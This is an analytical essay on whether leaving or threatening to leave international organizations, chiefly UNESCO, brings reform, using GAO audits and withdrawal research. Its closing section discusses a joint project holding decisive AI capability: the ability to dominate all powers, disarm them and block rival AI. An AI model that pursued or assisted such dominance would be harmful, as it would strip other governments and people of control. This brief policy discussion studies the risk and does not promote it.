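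Many of the Americans who worked with UNESCO wanted the United States to stay. The State Department had consulted 13 federal agencies and its overseas missions, and none of the 83 embassies and consulates that replied recommended leaving. The National Science Foundation saw no obvious replacement for UNESCO in its scientific role. The National Academy of Sciences estimated that the United States would need $14 million in interim funding for the scientific programs that mattered most to it. But the president's science adviser favored leaving because he thought only a small part of UNESCO's science program was real science.

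Congressman Jim Leach, an Iowa Republican, introduced one bill to delay the withdrawal by a year and another to require congressional approval. Neither became law. Time's *UNESCO Farewell* (1984) quotes his objection that it was hard to see how the United States could protect its views "from an empty chair".

James Scheuer, a Democrat from New York, called the original decision to leave a way of "throwing a pound of raw meat to the radical right". But after his own investigation and the GAO report, he concluded that leaving was correct. He blamed M'Bow for UNESCO's problems and thought M'Bow could still fix them, but he also held Western governments partly responsible for letting M'Bow gain so much power.

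No other government publicly supported the American decision to withdraw in the first half of 1984. France and Canada regretted it, and the Netherlands urged the United States to stay. Representatives of other members told congressional staff that they worried more about losing American ideas and leadership than about losing American money.

Leach's argument was weaker on the budget, where the United States had lost a vote by 101 to 11 and one more vote would not have changed the result. But UNESCO settled most questions by consensus, and a persistent delegation could influence those. In 1982 and 1983, for example, American negotiators had helped add studies of government censorship and of the press's role as a watchdog to UNESCO's program, which they could not keep doing as observers.

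Congress also had a domestic reason to accept the withdrawal. It had frozen total American payments to the five largest international organizations, including UNESCO, at their 1983 level. UNESCO accepted $25.4 million as the final American contribution, partly because a rebate from an earlier budget had reduced what the United States owed. The smaller payment left enough under the freeze to pay the other four in full.

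### The British and Singaporean exits

At the start of the US notice year, Britain planned to stay in UNESCO, at least for the time being, and "fight for reform within", as Baroness Young, a Foreign Office minister, put it. It put its own proposals on the Executive Board's agenda in May 1984 and had a seat on the temporary committee. On December 5, however, it gave notice that it would leave at the end of 1985.

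In its notice, Britain acknowledged that UNESCO had made progress and listed nine areas in which further reform could still persuade it to stay. According to Mourik, who was coordinating the Western governments that wanted reform, Britain was asking for much less than the United States. It did not want the structural changes that would have protected the Western minority. Its demands were therefore easier for the other members to meet, and its notice period ended after the 1985 General Conference, which had the power to meet them.

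Mourik feared that this would weaken the pressure for reform. Once the United States left, it would have to rely on Britain to negotiate on its behalf, and he did not expect Britain to ask for more than Britain itself wanted.

Newell had advised in 1983 against openly encouraging other countries to leave. A year later, other members, including some Western governments, accused Britain of relying on misleading information from Jean Gerard, the American ambassador to UNESCO, who had made a secret lobbying trip in November 1984. McHugh does not say what Gerard told the British. The accusers wanted Britain to stay, but if they were right, its decision was not entirely independent evidence that UNESCO had failed to reform.

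Britain left on December 31, 1985, and Singapore left on the same day.

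## What changed at UNESCO and what the withdrawals caused

UNESCO removed $91.2 million from its 1986–1987 budget because the United States had left, and another $17.9 million because Britain and Singapore followed. These figures come from a memorandum that UNESCO sent to the British House of Commons in 1990, when Britain was considering whether to rejoin. A copy is in the World Bank's archive folder *United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization*, along with the report of the Commons Foreign Affairs Committee. The remaining members did not raise their dues to fill the gap, though some voluntarily gave about $10 million in total.

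In 1991 UNESCO invited GAO to assess what had changed since GAO's 1984 review, and this time GAO got all the information it asked for. It interviewed about 200 employees and tested samples of personnel decisions, contracts and payments, but it did not judge whether UNESCO's programs were politically biased. GAO's *Status of Improvements in Management, Personnel, Financial, and Budgeting Practices* (1992) found that "very little management reform" took place until after November 1987, when members elected Federico Mayor to succeed M'Bow.

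### M'Bow's last years

UNESCO acknowledged in its memorandum that the secretariat did not carry through the 13 reforms the Executive Board had adopted, partly because of the shock of losing so much money. The secretariat eliminated more than 700 posts. It held 179 meetings in 1986–1987, down from 252 in the previous two years, and issued 134 publications, down from 196. But until 1987 the program kept the same general outline, including several of the controversial parts.

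For three years, the loss of money mostly made UNESCO do less of the same things. Newell had expected it to force UNESCO to set priorities.

Some reforms did begin under M'Bow. GAO's June 1992 testimony to Congress lists 18 management reforms, of which four began in 1986, two in 1987 and twelve between 1988 and 1991. The four from 1986 were clearer information on inflation in the budget, a constant exchange rate, new planning criteria and the first evaluations of what programs had achieved. They addressed some of the complaints of 1984, but M'Bow kept all his decision-making powers.

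### What improved under Mayor

The number of activities UNESCO funded fell from 2,041 in 1988–1989 to 1,354 in 1990–1991. An activity is the smallest unit of its work, such as one seminar or one publication. GAO searched the accounts for the 687 missing activities and found no sign that staff had hidden them under other headings.

The fall of a third was smaller than it sounds, because many of the activities were tiny. Four on educating migrant workers had received between $4,651 and $7,388 each, and four on disarmament less than $3,000 each.

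GAO also reported that the five largest subprograms in each field now received a larger share of that field's money. In science, their share rose from 39 to 67 percent. But UNESCO had also cut the number of subprograms from 130 to 64, which can raise that share without any change in spending. If ten subprograms get $1 million each, for example, merging them in pairs raises the top five's share from half the money to all of it. GAO's other measure, an index that runs from 0 (equal funding) to 1 (all funding in one program), rose only from 0.18 to 0.25.

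The change in who made decisions is clearer. M'Bow had personally approved hundreds of contract extensions a year. GAO examined 104 decisions from 1991 on hiring, transfers and program budgets, and found that officials to whom Mayor had delegated these powers had made 102 of them.

The Executive Board also began to supervise the secretariat. It had largely ignored the external auditor in the early 1980s, but in 1990 it formed a group to follow up on the auditor's 18 latest recommendations. The secretariat carried out ten of them, found alternatives for three, was still working on three and rejected two. In 1991 the Board agreed to create a committee of financial experts, an idea it had turned down three times since 1984.

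A new appraisal system rated staff on their work, whereas the old one had described their personal characteristics. By October 1991 supervisors had rated 631 of 2,697 employees. Four got the lowest grade, and UNESCO dismissed three of them. The system was still lenient, since 72 percent of those rated got one of the top two grades.

### What did not improve

UNESCO still knew little about whether its programs worked. It had commissioned 15 impact evaluations since 1986, which covered 8 percent of its activities and less than 3 percent of its program spending. Some were superficial. One evaluator had two weeks to assess what a regional research center had achieved in twelve years. Another sent a questionnaire to 44 governments and got 19 usable replies, all positive.

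UNESCO introduced time limits on consultants' contracts in 1990, but the personnel office could not enforce them because 316 of the 755 contracts, or 42 percent, were missing from its computer roster. GAO identified only 27 of the missing contracts as headquarters contracts, so the main problem was probably that field offices did not report the contracts they signed. The secretariat fixed this quickly, and by March 1993 it had a single database of temporary staff, according to GAO's follow-up letter to Congress.

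About 73 percent of UNESCO's staff still worked in Paris, almost the same share as in 1984, while WHO kept about 70 percent of its staff outside headquarters. UNESCO spent 44 percent of its money in the field, but it had no criteria for deciding which work belonged there.

UNESCO eventually carried out ten of the twelve recommendations GAO made in 1992. The other two asked for criteria and detailed plans for moving work to the field. According to GAO's record of the recommendations, those two were dropped because budget constraints forced UNESCO to pull work back to a central location. Before it left, Britain had complained that resources were concentrated in Paris. The loss of British and American dues probably made that complaint harder to resolve.

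### Restraint or arithmetic

GAO calculated how fast the regular budget grew after removing inflation and exchange-rate changes.

| Budget period | Real growth per year (%) |
|---|---|
| 1977–1978 | 7.5 |
| 1979–1980 | −1.0 |
| 1981–1983 | 1.0 |
| 1984–1985 | 7.9 |
| 1986–1987 | −14.3 |
| 1988–1989 | −2.2 |
| 1990–1991 | 2.3 |
| 1992–1993 | 1.8 |

These are annual rates, as GAO's methods appendix confirms. A fall of 14.3 percent a year compounds to 26.6 percent from one two-year budget to the next (0.857² ≈ 0.734).

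The departures account for almost exactly that much. UNESCO's memorandum gives the 1986–1987 regular budget as $328.2 million, which seems to include $38.7 million that members added to cover currency losses. Without that, the budget was about $289 million. Adding back the $109.1 million that UNESCO removed gives an original budget of about $399 million, so the departures cut it by 27 percent. The three countries had paid about 30 percent of all dues, but UNESCO also has some other income.

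The departures therefore produced the cut, but the threat to leave probably helped stop the budget's growth. If the departures removed 27 percent and the budget fell by a little less than 27 percent, the original $399 million must have been nearly flat in real terms, whereas the previous budget had grown by 7.9 percent a year. The Executive Board had recommended zero growth for 1986–1987 during the US notice year, when members still had some hope of reversing the decision to leave.

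The later figures are less impressive. GAO found that growth averaged 2.5 percent a year before the withdrawal (1977–1983) and 0.6 percent afterward (1988–1993), leaving out the four years in between because the withdrawal had distorted them. But growth was back to about 2 percent a year in 1990–1993. GAO attributed this to staff pay, which rose faster than inflation. UNESCO did not count the pay increases as growth because it had agreed to follow UN-wide pay scales.

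The United States belonged to both FAO and the ILO, so their budgets can be compared with UNESCO's. From 1988 to 1993, FAO's budget grew by an average of 0.7 percent a year and the ILO's shrank by 1.0 percent. UNESCO without the United States was thus no more frugal than these two agencies, where the United States could still argue and vote.

### Did the withdrawals bring in Mayor?

In a 1990 review of UNESCO, described in Physics Today's *Bush Administration Dashes Hopes for US Rejoining UNESCO*, the State Department claimed that the departures had spurred some reforms, principally Mayor's election. This is plausible, because the members choosing a director-general in 1987 knew that the quarrel with M'Bow had cost UNESCO funding, and they had reason to want somebody who might bring the money back.

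But the withdrawals did not shorten M'Bow's second term, which ended in 1987. By then he had been in office for thirteen years and had made enemies among governments that stayed. If the United States and Britain had remained members, they could have campaigned and voted against a third term. Their departures may have made a new director-general more likely, but there is no good way to tell by how much.

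The American panel that monitored UNESCO after the withdrawal concluded that significant change would not happen under M'Bow. That conclusion fits GAO's dates, but the panel was not neutral. One of its members, Edwin Feulner, was president of the Heritage Foundation, which had campaigned for withdrawal, as he told a Senate committee (Feulner 1989).

Replacing M'Bow was not enough to fix the secretariat. In December 1988 Mayor appointed a commission of outside experts under Knut Hammarskjöld to study its management. A year later the commission reported that UNESCO had "a serious problem of leadership at all levels", with poor morale, low productivity and confusion about who was responsible for what. Mayor had been in office for two years by then, but he had chosen to settle the program first and leave personnel matters until members had approved a new six-year plan.

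Mayor responded to the commission in February 1990 by promising to cut posts at headquarters, but the same directives created 44 senior posts and abolished only three. The Commons committee reported an estimated cost of $6.2 million over two years and said he had made the appointments without following normal procedures. The State Department counted 33 new posts, and Mayor disputed its figures. The Executive Board later criticized him for bypassing the hiring rules, which M'Bow had also done.

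### Pressure from inside and outside

Members that had stayed did much to restrain Mayor. At the 1989 General Conference he asked for 2.5 percent more money, and they refused. They also made him find $9.1 million within the budget for old debts and medical costs. The Commons committee questioned whether zero budget growth reflected a real commitment by UNESCO or just pressure from members. For a government worried about spending, only the pressure mattered, and it came from countries with a vote.

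The two large absentees still had some influence because UNESCO wanted them back. John Bolton, the assistant secretary of state who led the 1990 review, argued that the United States had more leverage as a "sought-after non-member" than as one vote among 161 others. UNESCO's behavior partly supports his argument. Mayor visited both countries often, opened UNESCO's files to GAO and gave evidence to the Commons committee in person. Four of the personnel reforms on GAO's list began in 1990, the year both governments published their reviews. In its memorandum, UNESCO denied making its changes in response to any particular government, but it had an obvious reason to deny this to its other members.

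The State Department also claimed credit in its comments on GAO's 1992 report, calling its insistence on real change "a significant factor" in UNESCO's progress. Two years earlier, Bolton had told reporters that "little or any true reform" had taken place, according to JTA's *U.S. Cites UNESCO's Anti-Israel Tilt as Reason for Not Rejoining Agency*. Both statements can be true, since much happened between those dates, but the department was judging its own policy each time.

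The political programs changed mainly for other reasons. In October 1988 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told UNESCO that an exaggerated ideological approach had undermined its tolerance, and he accepted Soviet responsibility. He also endorsed reforms that the United States had demanded, according to the Los Angeles Times' *It’s Time to Rejoin UNESCO*. Tim Sainsbury, the British minister responsible for relations with UNESCO, told the Commons committee that the speech and later events had made Britain's areas of concern much easier to deal with.

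A year after the speech, the General Conference adopted a communications program that upheld the free flow of information and mentioned the New World Information and Communication Order only as history. Mayor had proposed the compromise text, and members of every political group accepted it. Soviet policy was changing in all areas at the time, so the American withdrawal from UNESCO is very unlikely to have caused the shift.

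### Reforms that lapsed

In early 1993 UNESCO adopted a promotion policy based on merit and open competition. But by 1998–1999 UNESCO and its external auditor were again finding that managers had broken the personnel rules, leaving it with too many directors. A new round of reforms then cut the number of directors by almost half and resumed competitive promotions, according to GAO's *Status of Reforms and Budgets of the United Nations Educational, Scientific, and Cultural Organization* (2003).

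The field offices had a similar problem. UNESCO kept opening them after it had dropped its plan to move work out of Paris. By 2000 it had 70 field locations, 38 of them opened since 1990, and many were small or overlapped with others. It had closed 22 by 2003. The Joint Inspection Unit (2000) also found the secretariat's structure "far too complex and fragmented".

The regular budget looked better, since members had held it at $544 million for six years and its value in 2000–2001 was almost the same as in 1984–1985 after inflation. This comparison does not adjust for exchange rates, so it isn't directly comparable with GAO's earlier growth figures. Voluntary contributions had grown eightfold and now paid for about half of UNESCO's programs. Much of this money came from Brazil for projects there. Some members told GAO that voluntary money might not support the priorities they had set. The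 United States had left partly because the budget was growing too fast, but UNESCO had since grown mainly through voluntary money, which members did not control through budget votes.

### Why Britain and the United States came back

In March 1990 the Commons committee saw no reason Britain should not rejoin in a year if Mayor could show real evidence of reform, but the government decided to stay out for the time being. By 1993 UNESCO had done most of what GAO asked, but Britain did not rejoin until July 1, 1997, two months after the Labour Party won a general election. The change of government explains that date much better than anything that happened at UNESCO in 1997, though the earlier reforms probably made the decision easier to defend.

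Staying out of UNESCO had hurt Britain in some ways. For a while UNESCO refused to give contracts to citizens of countries that had left, and British experts on cultural heritage told the committee that their influence had declined rapidly. British scientists lost less because they could stay in several of UNESCO's research programs. Britain also remained a member of the oceanographic commission, but its scientists found that being outside UNESCO weakened their influence there.

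The American return took longer. An official review in 1993 concluded that rejoining, perhaps in fiscal year 1996, was in the national interest, according to a 1995 report in Physics Today. McHugh records that President Clinton, in a 1995 letter, credited UNESCO with reform but cited budget limits. Membership would have cost about $65 million a year. The Heritage Foundation's *Stay Out of UNESCO* reports that Clinton officials called money the only remaining obstacle, though the foundation still objected to UNESCO's management.

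President George W. Bush announced the US return in September 2002, in the same speech in which he asked the UN General Assembly to act against Iraq. He said UNESCO had been reformed. Six months later, GAO found that the reforms were still in their early phases and that more than 900 recommendations from UNESCO's own auditors remained open. The United States rejoined on October 1, 2003.

Foreign policy seems to have determined when Bush decided to rejoin UNESCO, although UNESCO had to reform enough for him to defend the decision. He had a strong reason to show goodwill toward the UN while he sought its support. If reform had determined the timing, the United States would more likely have rejoined around 1993, when its own officials were satisfied, than in 2003, when UNESCO was fixing problems that had recurred.

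UNESCO met most of the auditors' requests and then waited another ten years for its largest former contributor to return. The head of another organization who saw this delay would also have less reason to make unpopular changes in the hope of winning a member back.

### Palestine and the second cycle

The next dispute was over Palestinian membership, which UNESCO's management could not fix. The General Conference put off a Palestinian application in 1989. Congress then passed laws in 1990 and 1994 barring American payments to UN agencies that admitted Palestine as a full member. In October 2011 UNESCO's members admitted it anyway, by 107 votes to 14 with 52 abstentions, and the United States stopped paying.

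The law let American diplomats threaten to stop paying before the vote, but it left them nothing to bargain with afterward. The president could not resume payment in return for a smaller concession, and the members were not going to expel Palestine. The United States lost its vote in the General Conference in 2013. It withheld about $80 million a year and built up more than $550 million in arrears, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO)*.

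In October 2017 the first Trump administration gave notice that it would leave UNESCO. State Department officials suggested that the decision was partly due to the growing arrears, which the United States had built up by withholding its dues. The administration also complained of bias against Israel and called for fundamental reform. The withdrawal took effect on December 31, 2018, and Israel left at the same time.

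The United States returned in July 2023, although Palestine, whose admission had started the dispute, was still a member. Congress had passed a temporary waiver that allowed payments. Washington came back to counter China, which the Biden administration argued had gained influence at UNESCO while the Americans were away.

On July 22, 2025, the second Trump administration announced another withdrawal, objecting to UNESCO's work on social and cultural causes and, again, to Palestinian membership. Under UNESCO's notice rule, the withdrawal is due to take effect on December 31, 2026. The United States was therefore still a member when the General Conference approved the 2026–2027 budget in autumn 2025, whereas it had already left by the time of the 1985 conference.

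This departure should also hurt UNESCO less. Audrey Azoulay, the director-general when the United States gave notice, said American money made up about 8 percent of UNESCO's total budget. UNESCO had gone without American dues for much of the previous fourteen years and had found other donors, so threatening to withhold them again gave the United States less leverage than it had in 1983.

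## How often leaving or threatening to leave brings reform

Governments have withdrawn from international organizations hundreds of times, so UNESCO's history alone is weak evidence of how well withdrawal works. Researchers have collected most of the other cases, but they have counted exits and returns much more thoroughly than reforms.

### When a threat should work

Other members will believe a state's threat to leave if the state would be better off outside the organization than staying on the current terms. Whether they give in depends on how much its departure would hurt them compared with the concession it wants. The state must also be willing to stay once it has the concession, because otherwise the others would make the reform and still lose the member.

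When a member threatens to leave, the others should concede if (p − q) × L > C, where p and q are the chances of departure without and with the concession, L is the loss from a departure and C is the cost of conceding. Suppose a departure would cost the other members $30 million a year, the concession would cost them $15 million, and they think the member is 90 percent likely to leave if they refuse. If conceding would lower that chance to 10 percent, it would save them an expected $24 million (0.8 × 30), so they should concede. If it would lower the chance only to 70 percent, it would save them $6 million, so they should refuse. In 1984 UNESCO's members had good reason to think that conceding would barely change the chance of an American departure, because American officials had suggested that no reform would be enough.

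Leaving also hurts the state that leaves. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025), in *Exit from International Organizations*, found that after an exit, political risk firms are more likely to downgrade the country, other governments are less likely to sign treaties with it, and it is less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. A government that would face these consequences will find it harder to convince others that it means to leave. At least the last consequence does not apply to the United States, which has a permanent seat on the Council.

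Small countries were supposed to benefit from the right to leave too. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* quotes an adviser to the US State Department who argued, when governments founded the IMF, that this right "acts as a brake" on large shareholders, who would not want to drive small members out. But the Fund survived easily when Poland left in 1950, Cuba in 1964 and Indonesia in 1965. These exits suggest that the other members would not concede much to keep a small one, though they don't test the adviser's claim directly, because none of the three countries left because large shareholders had outvoted it.

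### Counting exits and threats

Organizations do not report departures to any central register, so Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas searched news archives and added information from the organizations' records and earlier research. They found 488 exits between 1914 and 2022. There were 387 withdrawals, or three to four a year, and 101 suspensions, in which the remaining members pushed a country out. The number of withdrawals has not risen in recent years. News reports probably miss some exits from obscure bodies and are even more likely to miss threats that diplomats made in private.

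In an explainer for Good Authority, a political science website, the two researchers report that only 90 of the 534 organizations had ever lost a member through withdrawal. About two-thirds of withdrawals were attempts to negotiate change, but exit alone rarely led to deep change. The research does not measure how often leaving works, so the researchers' judgment that it "rarely" leads to deep change is the closest available answer. In a 2026 interview for Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions*, they said they had left how organizations adapt to an exit for future research.

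Governments threaten to leave much more often than they actually leave. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that, by some calculations, about 90 percent of threats never lead to an exit. A government may drop a threat because it got what it wanted, because it was bluffing or because it lost an election, so this figure does not show how often threats work.

The 90 percent figure also depends on what counts as a threat. Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi, in *International Organizations in Turbulent Times*, studied 73 regional organizations between 1945 and 2022 and counted more than 120 threats and more than 50 exits. If every exit followed one of those threats, governments carried out about four in ten threats. If the exits and threats were separate cases, exits made up about three in ten of the total. Regional bodies may be different, but the researchers also probably used a stricter definition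 of a threat. The exits were unevenly spread. COMESA, a trade bloc in eastern and southern Africa, lost several members, the EU lost one, and ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, lost none.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas estimated in 2024 that 40 percent of states that leave come back, and in 2026, with several more years of data, they put the share at about half. But a return is weak evidence that the exit worked, partly because it can take decades. The United States left 12 organizations between 1919 and 2011 and rejoined six. It rejoined the ILO five years after giving notice, but took 52 years to return to the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, which coordinates marine research. The median for the six was 14 years, by which time most of the people involved in the original dispute could have retired.

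### Whether organizations survive

In the 2024 study, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas mainly examined whether withdrawals kill organizations. They followed 532 organizations from 1909 to 2014 and counted one as dead if it had fewer than three members left, had not held a meeting of all members for ten years or had closed its secretariat. They did not count organizations that merged with others or had a successor. By this definition 136 died, and the risk of death in any one year was about 0.7 percent.

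For each organization and year, the study recorded whether a member had announced its withdrawal the year before. It then estimated how much an announcement changed an organization's risk of death, adjusting for the organization's region, size and subject and for the world wars.

When any member announced its withdrawal, the estimated risk that the organization would die rose by 58 percent, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 60 percent to a sixfold increase. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude that ordinary withdrawals do not make death more likely, though a safer conclusion is that deaths are too rare for the data to settle the question. In an earlier draft, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, they concluded that an organization was more likely to die when a larger share of its members left, but the published version shows no clear link.

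When a founding member announced that it would leave, the organization's estimated risk of death was about five times as high. This may be because founders leave organizations that are already failing. The end of the Cold War, for example, explains both why several founding members left the Warsaw Pact and why it collapsed.

Most surprisingly, withdrawals by economically powerful members seemed to help organizations survive. These members are states whose economies rank among the organization's three largest or in the top fifth of its membership. The estimated coefficient was −36.989. Read literally, this means that the announcement of such a withdrawal cut an organization's risk of death to less than a trillionth of its normal level.

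No real event could have such an effect. A coefficient of this size almost certainly means that none of the organizations in the sample died in the year after a powerful member announced its withdrawal. With no deaths in that group, the model's estimate of the risk moves toward zero. The data include about 100 withdrawals by powerful states. At the normal risk of 0.7 percent a year, there would be about a 50 percent chance of no deaths after 100 announcements (0.993¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.50), even if the announcements had no effect. When von Borzyskowski and Vabulas used the year the withdrawal took effect instead of the year it was announced, the results for both powerful and founding members were no longer statistically significant.

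Powerful states left 51 organizations, of which 44 survived and five died. The study does not explain what happened to the other two, which may be the International Tin Council and the International Road Transport Union, since the dataset lacks the final years of both. Three of the five that died were commodity bodies, which tried to support the price of a raw material and lost their purpose as governments turned to free markets.

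The tin council is also an exception to the study's claim that no organization died after the United States left it. The United States did not sign the council's new agreement in 1982, and the council died in 1990. The study's own table lists it among the deaths. But the council died because new technology and competition from countries outside it pushed tin prices down, so its death is not good evidence that the American exit killed it.

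### Survival is not obedience

An organization can survive a withdrawal by meeting the departing state's demands or by ignoring them. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas classify powerful states' withdrawals by whether the organization reformed and whether the state came back.

| | The state returned (49%) | The state stayed out (51%) |
|---|---|---|
| The organization reformed | United States and UNESCO, 1983–2003 | United States and UNIDO, from 1995 |
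| The organization did not reform | South Africa and the International Organization for Migration, 1980–1997 | Australia and the International Bauxite Association, 1991 (the association died); United States and the Rhine navigation commission, 1964 (the commission survived) |

The percentages cover 108 withdrawals. The researchers looked into reform in only some of them, so they could not say what share belongs in each row, which is what a government would most want to know before leaving.

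South Africa's case shows that an organization can survive a member's withdrawal and later regain that member without reforming. The International Organization for Migration excluded apartheid South Africa from its meetings in 1973, and South Africa withdrew in 1980. It rejoined in 1997, after it had reformed by ending apartheid.

The EU also survived Britain's departure without giving Britain what it wanted. Public support for European integration rose in the remaining countries after voters there watched Britain's difficult exit.

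Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also found that organizations were less likely to die if the departing state later returned. This result is partly automatic, because a state cannot rejoin an organization that has died. Survival is also a poor measure of how well an organization solves the problems it was created for, as The Loop's *Trump’s ‘America First’ approach has targeted international institutions* points out.

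### Four cases

The clearest success is the United States' threat to leave the Universal Postal Union. The union sets the rules for international mail, including what one country's postal service pays another to deliver its letters and small packages. The old rates made it cheap for Chinese sellers to ship small packages to American customers. In 2018 the Trump administration gave notice that it would leave. In September 2019 the members agreed to let countries that receive a lot of mail set their own delivery rates, and the United States withdrew its notice before it took effect.

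This case fits the bargaining conditions well. The United States could have tried to negotiate mail agreements with other countries one by one, and the others would have lost easy access to a very large market. Its demand was specific, and the members could meet it with a single decision during the notice period. Once they did, the United States had no reason to leave. But the members themselves had set the rates it objected to, so the threat won it a better deal from other governments and did not correct anything the staff had done.

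The US exit from the ILO took longer to produce results. The ILO gives votes to worker and employer delegates as well as governments. The United States complained that those from communist countries were not independent of their governments, and that the ILO was taking up political disputes. It gave notice in 1975, left in 1977 and returned in 1980, when President Carter said that members had strengthened the delegates' independence, investigated human rights violations in countries including the Soviet Union and made the organization less political.

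The changes Carter listed match the American complaints, though he had reason to present the return as a success. The ILO's members had two years' warning and still did not do enough to keep the United States in, so the departure may have persuaded them more than the threat did. The United States also returned within a single presidency, much sooner than it did to UNESCO, so a change of government in Washington cannot explain the return.

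The US government announced in 1995 that it would withdraw from UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, arguing that UNIDO was ineffective and duplicated the work of other agencies. UNIDO lost a quarter of its budget and reformed, cutting staff and restructuring. Its director-general later tried to persuade the United States to return, without success.

The reforms did win UNIDO support from other governments. Britain and Germany decided to stay because of them, and Denmark and Switzerland promised extra voluntary money. Australia had left in 1988 and rejoined in 1992, when an earlier reform was under way and UNIDO's contracts looked promising for Australian companies. Britain nevertheless left in 2012, and eight other countries, including Denmark, had followed by 2017.

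Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that one state's exit does not usually lead others to leave, but is more likely to when the departing state is economically or politically powerful. The others may be following its example, or they may share its complaints. Either way, a secretariat that loses one large member has reason to worry that more states will leave.

Threats to leave the International Whaling Commission worked in some disputes but not in others. In 1959, several whaling countries threatened to leave over catch quotas. When the commission adjusted its policies, Britain and Japan dropped their threats. The Netherlands left anyway but returned in 1962 after further changes. In 1982, the members agreed to stop commercial whaling. Canada left that year, and Japan announced its departure in 2018 after many failed attempts to negotiate.

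Members can compromise on a whaling quota by choosing a number between the two sides' demands. A complete ban leaves less room for compromise, and by the 1980s most members wanted one. Giving in to Japan would have meant giving up the policy they valued most. Japan's departure also made the commission more united.

### Why successful threats are hard to find

A threat to leave usually prevents the exit if it works, so recorded exits are mostly cases where bargaining failed. Suppose governments make 100 threats and carry out ten. If 40 of the other 90 win a concession and one of the ten exits does, a researcher who studies only exits will find a success rate of 10 percent, while the rate for all threats is 41 percent.

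The success rate of actual threats can also overstate how well a threat would work for a government with less leverage, because governments are more likely to threaten when they expect to win. In a later study, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas cite their 2023 article on when withdrawal threats achieve reform to support two points: how much a state would lose by leaving affects whether it can make a believable threat, and even important states do not always get what they want.

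Their work on what drives withdrawals also suggests why exits so often fail to bring reform. Many states leave after their preferences have diverged from those of the other members. They probably want changes that most of the others would dislike, so the others have more to lose by conceding. States are also more likely to leave when their power is declining, since they expect to have less leverage later, while a rising power can wait.

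In 2018 President Trump also threatened to leave NATO, complaining that members shared its costs unfairly. Other members then sped up their plans to spend 2 percent of national income on defense. But they had agreed on that target in 2014, the year Russia seized Crimea, so they already had another reason to spend more.

### Do more powerful organizations lose more members?

Researchers disagree on whether giving an organization more authority makes its members more likely to leave, and both sides have plausible arguments. A government has more reason to leave an organization that can overrule it than one that can only make recommendations. But governments also put more effort into building a powerful organization, benefit more from belonging to it and lose more by leaving.

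Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no systematic link between an organization's authority and how often members withdraw. They report that Dijkstra and Ghassim also found none, while Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild found more withdrawals from organizations with more authority. All these results come from organizations whose members had accepted that authority. Governments tend to delegate more when they expect to agree with the result, so the findings cannot show what would happen if governments gave the same powers to a body whose members wanted very different things.

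A recent example is the International Criminal Court, which has the unusual authority to put a country's leaders on trial. More countries are leaving the court as the United States increases its pressure on it, according to ABC News' *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (2026). The United States has never been a member, so it cannot threaten to leave, but it can still weaken the court if other countries leave.

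### The WHO exit and the list of 66

President Trump announced in 2020 that the United States would leave WHO, but the Biden administration reversed the decision before it took effect. Trump announced the withdrawal again in January 2025, and the United States left a year later. The cuts to WHO's budget and staff described earlier came mostly from the loss of American money, and they do not necessarily mean that WHO now works more as the United States wanted.

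The remaining members also adopted a pandemic treaty. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that they might not have agreed on such a broad and binding treaty if the United States had still been taking part. The American departure did not start the negotiations, which began in 2021, but it may have removed an obstacle near the end. If so, leaving reduced American influence over WHO's policy, because the other members could adopt rules that American diplomats would have resisted.

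In February 2025 Trump also ordered a review, due within 180 days, of every international organization to which the United States belonged. As a result, he announced on January 7, 2026, that the United States would withdraw from 66 international bodies, about half of them part of the UN system.

The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organizations, and Good Authority counts only six of them on the list. The six include the International Tropical Timber Organization, the International Lead and Zinc Study Group and the Colombo Plan, which promotes development in Asia. Most of the other entries are forums, funds, coalitions and parts of the UN. Some, such as the UN University, have no member states, so the United States cannot withdraw from them in the usual sense.

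Six exits would still be a record. The United States had previously left 18 organizations, never more than two in one year. Some of the six may not happen, because most organizations have waiting periods and the administration could change its mind. But the United States has since left another body, a European anti-corruption watchdog, in September 2026, according to ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (2026). In June it was threatening to leave the Organization of American States, according to Americas Quarterly's *The OAS’s Existential Challenge* (2026).

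The list leaves out the UN itself, the World Bank and NATO, where the United States has the most influence. The omission reflects a general problem with using exit as leverage. A powerful state can credibly threaten to leave a small body it cares little about, but it has little to gain from changing one. Changing a major organization would be worth more, but the threat is harder to believe because leaving would mean giving up a veto or a large share of the votes.

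The departures may also be aimed at American voters more than at the organizations. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas think Trump wants to show supporters he is acting against "woke" policies and government waste. If so, the administration can achieve its aim by leaving, and no concession from the Colombo Plan or the timber organization would help it as much.

Future American governments may rejoin some of these bodies. Democrats decisively won the November 2026 midterm elections, and *Trust, Not Announcements, Will Bring America Back to the UN* (Ryan 2026) considers whether the new Congress can begin to repair the country's standing at the UN. Congress can provide money, but rejoining would probably have to wait for a different president. The change of government would then explain the return better than any reform, as it did when Britain rejoined UNESCO in 1997.

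## Using these tools on a body with decisive AI capability

In every case so far, the largest member states were far stronger than the organization they wanted to control. The UN cannot make the United States pay its dues, and UNESCO could not stop three members from leaving. An organization that held the world's strongest AI might not stay weaker than its members.

AI capability is decisive if whoever controls it could prevail over everyone else combined. Researchers usually call this a "decisive strategic advantage", which *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that a project with this advantage might, for example, raise an army very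 quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building comparable AI.

Nobody knows whether AI could give anyone that much power. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI might be decisive against rivals with today's systems but not against rivals only slightly behind. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the opposite view, including Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of just months could be decisive if AI progress becomes fast enough. Governments founding a joint project would have to plan for both possibilities.

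### A joint project in three stages

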